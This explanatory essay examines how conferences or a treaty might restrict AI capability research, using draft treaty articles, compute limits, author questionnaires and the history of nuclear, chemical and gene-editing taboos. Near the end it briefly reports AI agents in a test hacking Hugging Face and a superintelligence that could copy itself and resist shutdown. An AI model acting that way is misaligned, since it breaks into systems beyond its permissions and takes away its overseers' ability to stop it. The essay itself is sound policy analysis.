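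A stricter reviewer might also consider the employer's goals. Many AI companies openly aim to build systems that surpass people at every cognitive task, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. But every paper from those companies would then fail, including safety papers, and under double-blind review the reviewer shouldn't know who employs the authors.

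Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute include a full draft treaty in their paper. They considered a purpose clause but found it too weak, citing the international protocol on blinding lasers, which bans weapons designed to blind people but does not stop anyone from making a blinding weapon by accident. Article I of their treaty therefore forbids both seeking to build superintelligence and activities that "materially advance" toward it, because nobody knows how close to superintelligence it is safe to get.

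The treaty also removes the need to prove intent. Under Article II, anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence, so an inspector has to show only that a project exceeded a limit. A conference could adopt the same presumption, but it would first need to set a limit.

### Categories of restricted research

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

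- improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would "significantly" raise capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed to reach it
- training methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. So the reviewer has to decide whether a paper improves the training of general-purpose systems, whether the gain is large enough, and whether the exception for applications covers the paper.

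Muon clearly meets the first condition, because the draft's definition of the methods behind leading models includes optimizers, along with architectures, tokenizers, data selection and training algorithms such as reinforcement learning. NeurIPS, by contrast, explicitly exempts optimizers.

The size of the gain is harder to judge. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress in one step, which most people would call dramatic. Muon's gain is about 2-fold in Moonshot's tests but as low as 1.1-fold in others, and a reviewer who trusted the lower figure would let it through.

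ScaleRL is ambiguous in a different way. Its recipe contains only published techniques. Its curve helps researchers choose between training methods but does not itself train models, and helping with that choice may or may not count as improving a training method.

SWE-RL could qualify for the exception for applications, since repairing software is a specific task. But SWE-RL also reports that the training improved the model's results on five kinds of task outside software repair, including mathematics. That makes it a contribution to general capability, and a careful reviewer would probably restrict it. If the paper had left out those tests, the same method would have looked like an application.

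*Article VIII*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a broader version of the same article. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind leading models that raises capability or the efficiency of "AI development, deployment, or use". It also restricts research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It covers gains of any size and makes no exception for applications.

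This version covers all three example papers and a great many others. Among the papers whose impact statements appeared earlier, it would cover the optimizer AMUSE, the formula for mixing training data, the work on mixture-of-experts models and the methods for training software agents. Because its text includes efficiency in use, it would probably also cover a way for a hospital to run a leading language model on cheaper computers.

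How much the rule covers therefore depends heavily on the words "significantly" and "dramatically". They would make nearly every record in the NanoGPT speedrun legal, because the typical record made training less than 5% faster, even though the records together made it 31 times faster. If the words were removed, the rule would cover much of what researchers submit to NeurIPS. Scher and colleagues seem to lean toward this broad reading, since they write in their notes on Article VIII that the prohibition would have to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train" or more capable.

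#### Controlled and banned research

A Research Controls division within a new international body would sort restricted research into controlled and prohibited research. Researchers could continue controlled research, but governments would monitor it and give the division access to it. Governments would forbid prohibited research, which the website calls banned research, and would also forbid funding, teaching or publishing it.

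Neither text gives a criterion for sorting the two. Instead, the division interprets the categories, answers researchers' questions and moves the boundaries as the technology changes. In an emergency, the head of the international body could immediately change the boundary of restricted research for 30 days. Extending the change would require approval from an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China.

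Scher and colleagues modelled this on American nuclear secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information on certain subjects is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even someone at a private company. Since nobody could list every such idea in advance, officials decide from day to day what counts as secret.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) keeps the same definitions, under which controlled research is monitored and banned research is forbidden, but leaves open which research should belong in either category. A conference reviewer who was unsure about ScaleRL would have no division to consult.

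### A list of permitted methods

An institution could list the research it allows instead of the research it considers dangerous. Article IV of the draft would create an AI Technique Whitelist, and developers could use only the methods on it in training runs above a certain size. In a conference version, the reviewer would check whether the paper's method was on the list and, if it wasn't, send the paper for approval.

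A list of permitted methods spares the reviewer from forecasting, because it would stop anything not on the list, including methods nobody had anticipated. Biology's lists of dangerous agents missed mousepox because nobody had thought of it.

However, conferences publish research because it is new. No list in 2024 included Muon or any other optimizer invented that year, including the unsuccessful ones. The list would separate old methods from new ones, but whoever approved the new ones would still have to work out which mattered.

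ScaleRL combines published techniques, so it would probably pass, unless the list limited approval to particular combinations. Whether SWE-RL passes depends on how specific the entries are. It would pass if the entry were just "reinforcement learning", but if the entry were "reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers", SWE-RL would need approval to learn from the history of code repositories.

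The list makes more sense in the treaty, where it applies to large training runs and the limit is 10²² operations (single arithmetic steps on a chip). Muon first appeared in a run of less than an hour on eight H100 chips. At full speed, those chips perform about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations in an hour, some 350 times below the limit. Article IV would therefore have allowed Jordan and colleagues to invent Muon, but the broad version of Article VIII would not.

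Moonshot, by contrast, would have needed permission to use Muon for its Moonlight model. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and Moonlight uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (5.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²³ operations

Few developers train models of that size, and they already know which optimizer they plan to use. An approval body could handle their requests far more easily than the thousands of papers that present a new method each year.

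### Limits on computation or on efficiency gains

Rules based on computation are the easiest to state. Under the draft agreement, developers need approval above 10²² operations, may not train a new model with more than 10²⁴, and may not put more than 10²³ into further training of an existing model. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on If Anyone Builds It, calls its numbers best guesses that need more study.

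Scher and colleagues defend fixed numerical limits by pointing to arms control. In a 1974 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left less to argue about than a ban on "large" tests would have. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

To apply the limits to a paper, a reviewer adds up the operations in its largest training run. Muon's original experiments are far below every limit. An estimate like the one for Moonlight also puts SWE-RL's run of 1,600 steps on a 70-billion-parameter model below 10²² operations.

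ScaleRL is the only close case. Its longest run took about 100,000 processor-hours. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second, so at that speed the run would total

100,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 × 10²³ operations

That is more than three times the limit for further training. But chips rarely run at full speed during reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of the time generating its attempts. If the chips averaged less than 28% of full speed, the run was within the limit.

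So only the paper with the most expensive experiments is at risk, while Muon, probably the most widely used of the three, passes easily. Barnett similarly concluded that limits on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also expects better data and algorithms to sustain progress under a cap.

The limits would also weaken every year. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit for new models. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a developer could match R1 within the limit after about 15 months. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research mainly for this reason. Otherwise, they argue, the limit would have to keep falling until it covered ordinary people's computers.

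A conference might instead limit efficiency gains, for example by refusing any method with a multiplier above 1.3. This is closer to what people are worried about, but the reviewer would have to know the multiplier. Some published figures for Muon are above 1.3 and others are below it, ScaleRL has no single multiplier, and nobody has measured one for SWE-RL.

A limit on gains would also reverse authors' incentives. At present they benefit from a badly tuned baseline because it makes their method look better. Under a limit they would want to report the smallest gain they could defend, and reviewers would have to watch for understated gains instead of overstated ones.

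### A questionnaire for authors

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed that authors do the analysis themselves. They designed an "x-risk sheet", a form with 15 questions about existential risk, meaning a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They intended it for safety researchers, who would use it to show that their work made AI safer.

Eight of the questions concern how the work reduces risk, and six concern the balance between safety and general capability. Authors must explain how their paper improves safety more than capability, then describe how it could bring dangerous AI closer. Question 12 is the closest any existing form comes to a capability test. It lists 19 goals, including efficiency, scalability, reasoning, optimization and sequential decision making, and asks whether the work advances any of them or similar capabilities.

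Question 12 could be ticked for all three papers within a minute, for Muon because of efficiency and optimization, for ScaleRL because of scalability, and for SWE-RL because of reasoning and sequential decision making. Like the broad version of Article VIII, it identifies all three as capability research, whatever the size of the gain. But its list also includes prediction, classification and helpfulness, so a conference that refused every paper with a tick would reject most of its submissions.

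Hendrycks and Mazeika did not intend the sheet to be used that way. They state that no single answer settles whether a paper reduces existential risk, and they give no rule for combining the answers. They do recommend that researchers measure how a method affects both a safety score and an ordinary score, such as image-recognition accuracy. Hendrycks also worked on the later comparison of safety and capability benchmarks, which grew out of the same concern.

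The sample answers show how much discretion authors have. One sheet covers adversarial training, which teaches an image classifier to withstand deliberately corrupted pictures. The method makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures, so the sheet lists it as a gain for safety. The sheet mentions that other researchers used adversarial training to improve language models, but its capability boxes are empty because that improvement came from someone else's paper.

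To encourage such analyses, the organisers of a safety workshop at NeurIPS set aside $50,000 for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk, the same amount they set aside for the best papers (announced in *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*).

*The Expertise Problem* (2022), on training models with feedback from people who know different things, includes a completed sheet. It concedes that better models of human preferences might lead to further capability gains and so hasten existential risk. On the question about usual capabilities research, it answers that the work does not directly advance capabilities on any applied task. Both answers may be correct, but they don't help a reviewer decide whether to flag the paper.

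*Representation Engineering* (2023), on reading and steering a model's internal states, has a more persuasive answer. The method adjusts a model's behaviour without changing the underlying model, so it does not broadly improve general capability. A reviewer could check that claim by reading the methods section.

*HarmBench*, a set of tests for attacks on language models, used the sheet as late as 2024. Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote both *Representation Engineering* and *HarmBench*, so the sheet does not seem to have spread far beyond its inventors. NeurIPS, ICML and TMLR never added it to their rules.

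The sheet's main weakness is that the people who filled it in already cared about existential risk. Many other authors will finish a form in one sentence if it lets them, as they do with ICML's stock impact statement.

### Review before publication

The last option is to give up on a fixed rule and have experts read each paper before publication, with the power to delay it. One precedent is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets US agencies order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. The government has issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography patents over the decades.

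A panel still needs a question to answer. Finke discusses this problem for states deciding when to relax a limit on AI. They could ask an expert council how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limit. Governments might reject the answer because they weigh unemployment against extinction differently or are more or less cautious than the council.

A panel could not answer that question for a single paper. Suppose the panel put the total risk at 10% and attributed that risk equally to 10,000 papers. Each paper's share would be 0.001 of a percentage point, which no panel could distinguish from zero.

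Finke proposes instead giving the council specific technical problems and asking whether researchers have solved them. The equivalent question for a paper might be whether its method raises a fixed model's scores on a fixed set of tasks with the same amount of computation. Experts could answer this, but they would need computers and several weeks.

AI systems could do part of the work. A language model could sort every submission into the categories of Article VIII in a day, and more consistently than volunteers, but it would apply the same vague boundary. A coding agent could run small experiments, which might be enough to measure Muon's gain but not to check ScaleRL's forecasts.

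An expert panel would probably have approved Muon in 2024, when the evidence was a speed record on a tiny model. It might have held Muon back in February 2025, when Moonshot reported that it worked at scale, but the method was already public by then. The panel would have had a better chance of catching ScaleRL and SWE-RL, because both came from teams training fairly large models and reported results that a company could use immediately. But it would also have held back many similar papers that turned out not to matter, because even good forecasters raise mostly false alarms when important papers are rare.

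### What a reviewer could do in an hour

| Test | Muon | ScaleRL | SWE-RL | Likely error | Who could apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Misses nearly every contribution | A reviewer, in minutes |
| Categories in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Depends on which measurement the reviewer trusts | Unclear | Probably restricted | Misses small gains that add up | A reviewer for clear cases, an institution for the rest |
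| Categories on If Anyone Builds It | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Covers much ordinary research | A reviewer, but only an institution can separate controlled from banned |
| Permitted methods | Needs approval | Probably allowed | Depends on the wording of the list | Delays nearly every new method | A reviewer can look up a method, but an institution must keep the list |
| Limit on computation | Allowed | Borderline | Allowed | Misses methods that need only small experiments | A reviewer, if the authors report their computation |
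| Limit on efficiency gain | Depends on the baseline | No single figure | Not measured | Misses gains that appear only at scale | An institution that can run experiments |
| Author questionnaire | Capability research | Capability research | Capability research | Covers nearly every paper on methods | Authors and a reviewer, in an hour |
| Review before publication | Probably allowed in 2024 | Perhaps delayed | Perhaps delayed | Mostly false alarms, and some misses | An institution with experts and computers |

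A volunteer could apply the purpose clause, the computation limit and the questionnaire in an hour. The purpose clause allows all three papers, the questionnaire flags all three, and the computation limit separates them only by how much computation their experiments used. To separate papers by how much they contribute to capability, someone has to keep a list up to date, rerun experiments or rule on unclear cases, and a volunteer could not do any of that in an hour.

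A conference could still use a quick test to choose which papers get a slower one. Reviewers might ask authors to answer question 12 and send papers with a tick to experts. But so many papers would have a tick that the experts would have to read most of the conference's papers.

### Objections to restricting research, and replies

Critics object to the breadth of these restrictions. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) bluntly described the proposal as "you're not allowed to do AI research". Scher expected listeners to find this crazy but called it "only a little crazy", because governments already forbid some research, such as the development of biological weapons. That ban leaves nearly all of biology alone, but the talk acknowledges that AI differs from weapons in that its power and its danger increase together.

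Scher noted that a US law banning research by default could also violate the constitutional protection of free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on nuclear secrecy. This doubt applies to governments, not to private conferences, which can decline to publish what they like.

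Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they give three reasons for doing it here. Steady progress in algorithms would undermine any limit on computation. A sudden advance like the Transformer could do so with little warning. And researchers might find another kind of AI that needs much less computation than today's. These reasons explain why the categories have to be broad, but they don't help anyone decide whether a particular paper belongs in them.

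Another objection, as Finke points out, is that broad restrictions would forgo the benefits of better AI. This is why most proposals include a way to end the restrictions. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, but reply that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies it and that research on applications such as drug discovery could continue. People could also keep using existing AI systems.

The exception for applications protects less than it appears to, because a doctor who relies on a general-purpose language model benefits from the research that Article VIII restricts. If most of the benefits of AI will come from general models rather than specialised tools, the proposal would probably give up much more than its drafters suggest.

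Others think restriction is futile. *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (Mindplex, 2025), an opinion piece on the statement that Hinton and Bengio signed, calls the proposed ban an attempt to halt technological progress that will fail and may be dangerous. *Why a research ban?*, on If Anyone Builds It, argues instead that most people obey the law, and that making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations". That figure is a guess with no evidence behind it, but if progress depends on thousands of people building on each other's published work, deterring most of them would still slow it considerably.

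The objection about power is harder to answer. An office that can decide which ideas people may teach or publish could use that power for other purposes, and under the draft it would be accountable to a council of two governments. Companies that already had strong models could keep selling them, while nobody could legally train a better one.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the system and suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. They mainly reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built and kept control of superintelligence would put unrivalled power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That reply works only for someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. A person who thinks it is a century away would accept a powerful censor now to prevent a danger that may not arise in their lifetime.

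## What this means for a taboo that works through publication

A taboo would not need an office to police ideas, because the people who share it enforce it themselves. Researchers already have a taboo against plagiarism. Most would never try it, and anyone caught would lose colleagues' trust as well as the paper. Political scientists have studied how prohibitions this strong arise, mainly in the history of weapons, and their accounts suggest what a taboo on capability research would need.

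### How nuclear and chemical weapons became taboo

*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) traces how the first use of nuclear weapons became almost unthinkable. In this account, the taboo is a belief about using the weapons, not just the fact that nobody has used them since 1945. It is stronger than an ordinary norm because people associate the act with danger, expect awful consequences from it, and eventually stop weighing it as an option. It is also a bright line, since a country either has used a nuclear weapon or has not.

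Few people felt this way at first. Shortly after the war, about 86% of Americans surveyed approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the 1950s President Eisenhower's government tried to get people to accept small nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told colleagues in 1953 that "we must manage to remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". By the end of the decade both men had conceded that public opinion would not allow it.

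Richard Price did similar work on chemical weapons. In *Norms and Deterrence*, he and Tannenwald argue that fear of retaliation cannot explain why armies left nuclear and chemical weapons unused. American forces never gassed Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands, although gas would have been very effective there and Japan posed no threat of retaliating with gas.

In simplified form, both histories run the same way: people recognise the act, agree on a label for it, punish it, and finally stop considering it.

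It takes work to get people to recognise something as taboo. Tannenwald writes that stigmatising something begins with putting it in a separate category from similar things, and that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons "had to be created". President Truman helped create it by refusing to let the military keep the bombs and giving them to a civilian commission. In 1948, diplomats on a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, which gave people one term of condemnation for all of them.

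The sanction was mostly a loss of reputation. Dulles feared that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a local war, the world would see it as "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier". Internalisation took longer. From the 1960s governments wrote the restraint into treaties and military planning, and officials increasingly took it for granted. Price and Tannenwald add that people keep a taboo partly to protect their self-image. Gas became something that "civilised" nations did not use, at least on each other. When Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935–36, it argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation.

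### Why incremental research fails at the first step

When a conference accepts a paper on an optimizer such as Muon, nobody can say whether anyone has broken a taboo on bringing superintelligence closer, because specialists disagree about the gain even years later. The use of a nuclear bomb, by contrast, is obvious to everyone.

The other steps then cannot work. The label "capability research" fits nearly every paper on general methods, so a sanction would fall on whichever authors happened to get a worried reviewer. Authors who cannot tell which of their papers broke the taboo cannot learn to follow it. Even when the concern was specific, most ICLR authors who resubmitted a flagged paper had not changed their methods.

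Researchers' label for a large capability contribution, "state of the art", is a compliment. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) similarly notes that among countries, chemical and biological weapons carry a powerful stigma, while leading in AI brings prestige.

The nuclear line was invented, and diplomats have drawn other lines that experts thought arbitrary. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, but Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, pushed through a complete ban on its first use. Soldiers who thought that line was senseless could still tell gas from explosives, and armies could fight without gas. If a conference invented an equally crude line for AI, around every method that improves general-purpose systems, the line would take in much of the field.

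The nuclear taboo never covered research either. As Tannenwald notes, it forbids neither acquiring the weapons nor openly preparing to use them, so engineers could spend decades improving bombs without breaking it. It is a precedent for a taboo on the final act. Somebody has to decide to use a bomb, but a company might train an uncontrollable system without knowing that the training run would produce one.

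Reviewers would miss some of the work even with a perfect test, because preprints and companies' secret methods already bypass review. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that frontier models are also beginning to automate research, although people still choose the goals and check the results.

An AI system that does research might not share a human taboo. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), leading models showed little sign of the nuclear taboo in their reasoning, though GPT-5.2 consistently tried to limit the strikes it ordered.

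### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting child can pass on. On November 25, 2018, the public learned that twin girls had been born from embryos that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited with CRISPR, a tool for altering DNA at a chosen place. The edits were meant to make the girls resistant to HIV.

People could see what He Jiankui had done without a forecast. Leading genome scientists sharply reprimanded him four days after the news broke (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2018). The closing statement of their summit in Hong Kong, quoted in BioEdge's *He did it*, called the procedure "irresponsible" and contrary to international norms. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

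Journals could also recognise the act. MIT Technology Review reported that journals had rejected papers by Junjiu Huang, the first scientist to edit human embryos, and by He Jiankui.

Even so, the taboo did not prevent the experiment. He Jiankui had published nothing when the news came out, so peer review had played no part. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that he had expected criticism and defended the work as an ethical form of gene therapy. Some researchers knew of his plans and did not stop him, according to Science News Explores' *Some scientists ask for ban on the gene editing of babies*. In the same article, the Nobel laureate Paul Berg said that "clucking" about irresponsible experiments had not been enough.

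In March 2019, Berg and other scientists called in a *Nature* commentary for a global moratorium, under which countries would approve no such pregnancies unless certain conditions were met. The head of the US National Institutes of Health backed the idea, but BioEdge noted that several prominent scientists had not signed. In *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*, Greely (2019) wanted the leaders of science to deter such work and create ways to disclose plans for it. Disclosure would have moved the check forward to the months when colleagues knew but stayed quiet.

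So the taboo was broken even though it forbade an unmistakable act. Like the rules on pathogens, it also didn't restrict work on better tools. Journals readily published papers that made CRISPR more accurate, though each one brought edited babies closer, and the tool's inventors won a Nobel Prize in 2020. Biologists could accept this because starting a pregnancy is a separate step that a doctor has to take knowingly, and anyone who hears of it can condemn it without working out how much each earlier paper contributed.

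### Condemning an aim, a project or an employer

If papers are the wrong target, people could stigmatise something easier to see. The largest attempt so far is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published on October 22, 2025. Its single operative sentence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project.

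The list of signatories was meant to be surprising. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names the AI scientists Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell alongside the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and Prince Harry. In a poll the institute released at the same time, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

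The Statement condemns building superintelligence, and its introduction also objects to the "rush" toward it. The Statement doesn't object to AI tools, general capability or any research method. The inventors of Muon could sign it and post a faster optimizer the next day without contradicting themselves. The definition of superintelligence also varies. The introduction describes it as significantly outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release says "most", which AI would reach sooner.

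Russell said that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball's objection that no workable version would "feel nice to sign". He is probably right about a law, but a taboo can start from a sentence that many people are happy to sign, as long as somebody later applies it to actual cases.

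Aims are a promising target for a taboo because AI companies announce theirs. The taboo on chemical weapons owes much to the industry's own boasting. After the First World War, as Price and Tannenwald describe, American and British lobbies exaggerated the horrors of future gas attacks to win tariffs and keep the chemical warfare departments open. The public believed them and demanded a ban. An AI company that advertises superintelligence risks a similar reaction, but it can also change its advertising. A purpose clause at a conference has the same weakness, and it would have let all three example papers through.

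A taboo on a project is harder to evade by renaming the work. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asked governments to halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* rejects designs that let AI replicate itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. A reviewer could recognise a paper that openly aims to build a system that resists shutdown, and a taboo on that might well hold, since few researchers want to build one. Self-improvement is much harder to distinguish from other research. Reviewers could spot SpecForge, which is openly about self-improvement, but would probably pass SWE-RL, which trains models in the same programming skills.

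A researcher's employer is the easiest thing to identify. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* argues that if being an AI researcher became as shameful as being a eugenicist, most people who care about their reputation would leave the field. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this some support, since its case studies found that social attitudes strongly influence whether people pursue a technology. One commenter on the first piece replied, though, that "doing AI" is a much vaguer category than using human stem cells.

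Stigma against employers would also affect people whom its supporters want to keep. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in 2026 that about 1,337 employees of the major Western AI companies had asked the US government to help pace AI progress. Many safety researchers work for the same companies. The stigma would not affect an independent researcher who posts an optimizer on a personal website.

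### Vague norms that harden

Taboos need not begin with a precise rule. In 1899 a conference at The Hague banned shells filled with asphyxiating gas before anyone had made one. The delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Armies then used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. Yet Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have accepted the later bans, including the Geneva Protocol of 1925, if they could not have told themselves they were only repeating an old promise. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price described how the taboo grew stronger over the following century.

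Scher and colleagues likewise want to forbid superintelligence before it exists, and contrast this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to contain a threat that already existed. Governments have begun to make promises that require little of them. Aguirre reports that in September 2026 a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. If AI follows the chemical precedent, a vague sentence about loss of control in the NeurIPS Code of Ethics could matter a great deal in thirty years.

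The norm against gas grew stronger because people could see violations and because violators became ashamed of them. In 1915 Germany openly defended gas as no crueller than shells. In the 1980s Iraq did not admit to using it until the last year of its war with Iran. After the gas attack in Syria in 2013, both sides denied responsibility, which Price (2013) took as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger. Machine learning researchers, by contrast, still announce their efficiency gains in their abstracts. If they started hiding these gains, that would be a sign that a norm against publishing them was working.

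The campaign against nuclear testing is the best precedent for stigmatising small contributions to a shared harm. Each test in the 1950s added only a little radioactivity to the world. By 1953 scientists had found strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products, and the protests that followed helped to bring a testing moratorium in 1958 and a ban on atmospheric tests in 1963. This happened without anyone tracing a particular child's illness to a particular bomb, because instruments could detect the total fallout and each test was a conspicuous event with one government behind it. Capability research produces no such conspicuous event and leaves no residue that instruments can detect.

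A bad accident could change public feeling quickly. A few months after AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, world leaders met at the United Nations, and a UN scientific panel warned that week that safeguards were "unravelling". But the stigma from such an incident would probably attach to what people had seen, such as running agents without proper containment, rather than to the training methods that had made the agents so capable, which would be several steps removed from the incident.

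### Researchers judging their own work

Researchers know about their ideas long before a reviewer does. They know why they chose the topic, what their unreported experiments showed, and perhaps whether a company is waiting for the result. They can also drop a project early enough to make a difference.

Tannenwald counts the conscience of individual leaders among the ways the nuclear taboo grew. On August 10, 1945, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, Truman ordered a halt to further atomic bombing once he had received reports and photographs of the effects. The inventor of an optimizer can get no comparable evidence of what it will lead to, and knowing more about their own project does not tell them how it will work at a hundred times the scale.

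The best reason to expect personal restraint to work where review fails, however, is that a researcher can follow a much cruder rule than a conference can. Someone who avoids work on training efficiency may give up twenty harmless papers for every important one, but loses little because there are other things to study. A conference that rejected papers by the same rule would be wrong twenty times out of twenty-one, which would ruin its reputation.

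When abstaining from publication is left to personal judgement, only researchers who were already worried do it. The others can go on believing that another group would publish the idea anyway, and they will often be correct. Personal judgement can also be badly wrong in a clear case, as He Jiankui's was. A private scruple becomes a taboo only when colleagues expect it of each other, and they cannot enforce that expectation without some agreement about what counts as breaking it.

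### What ethics review could teach

Ethics review might still help a taboo form by giving researchers words for the problem. The United Nations could not make any country disarm, but Tannenwald thinks its resolutions and committees did a great deal for the nuclear taboo. The United States and the Soviet Union were both building up their arsenals, yet their diplomats felt obliged to attend disarmament talks for the sake of appearances, and in doing so spread their critics' language. The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" arose almost by accident. Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime science for the US government, drafted an early version mainly with biological weapons in mind.

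By analogy, it might not matter much if authors respond to a flag by changing only their wording. If papers routinely mentioned the risk of speeding up AI development, the field would have a shared label for it, which is one of the things a taboo needs. A few authors have already mentioned this risk voluntarily.

NeurIPS's forms currently exempt generic methods such as optimizers, which tells thousands of authors a year that this work raises no ethical question they need to discuss. A phrase that everyone copies can also lose its force, as ICML's stock statement has. "Weapons of mass destruction" became a term of condemnation because millions of people outside government were frightened of the weapons. Teachers' and actors' unions and Christian groups have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), so some of that outside pressure now exists for AI, though it is directed at companies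 and superintelligence, not conference papers.

### Whether such a taboo is wanted

Many people think the field is better off without such a taboo. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Catastrophic misalignment means that an advanced AI system acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results. They call a risk speculative if its true probability may be zero and further evidence could settle the question, as when astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth and then measured its path more carefully.

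"AI as Normal Technology" argues that organisations will catch dangerous systems early. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly would never get a more responsible job. The paper treats deception by AI models as an engineering problem and argues that the main defences belong outside the model, in better cybersecurity and stronger infrastructure. On this view, regulators are right to focus on how people use AI rather than how developers build it, and a reviewer who ignores general capability is doing nothing wrong.

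Narayanan and Kapoor also think openness protects people. If only a few companies know how to build the best models, only their staff have the access needed for serious safety research, and a flaw in one model can affect every product that depends on it. Restrictions on development would also weaken defenders, who need capable AI to find bugs before attackers do. They accept that their advice could backfire, since spreading powerful AI widely would make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared.

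The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreed with much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economics but thought the risks of AI were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that such action tends to grow into permanent control over what people may "build, publish, and research". They cited the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, during which it criminally investigated a programmer for releasing some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking.

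Part of this objection doesn't apply to a private taboo, because a conference that rejects a paper doesn't jail anyone, and the author can post the paper elsewhere. But a government has to write down its rules, and courts can strike them down, while a researcher whom colleagues quietly avoid has nowhere to appeal. That would be especially unfair when nobody can say what the researcher did wrong.

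The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the normal-technology view's premises that progress has strict speed limits, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about jobs in 2035, but expects AI to change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. A 2026 commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, points out that a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off, none of which a nuclear weapon can do.

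By Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition, evidence should be able to change the dispute. When AI agents break into a real company's systems during a test, that is some evidence that dangerous behaviour can get past the early checks the two rely on, though such agents are far from being a system that nobody can shut down. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also give efficiency research a larger role than most ethics reviewers would. They warn that a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could upset any attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They conclude that governments should prepare for such a breakthrough, and do not suggest that anyone refrain from publishing it.
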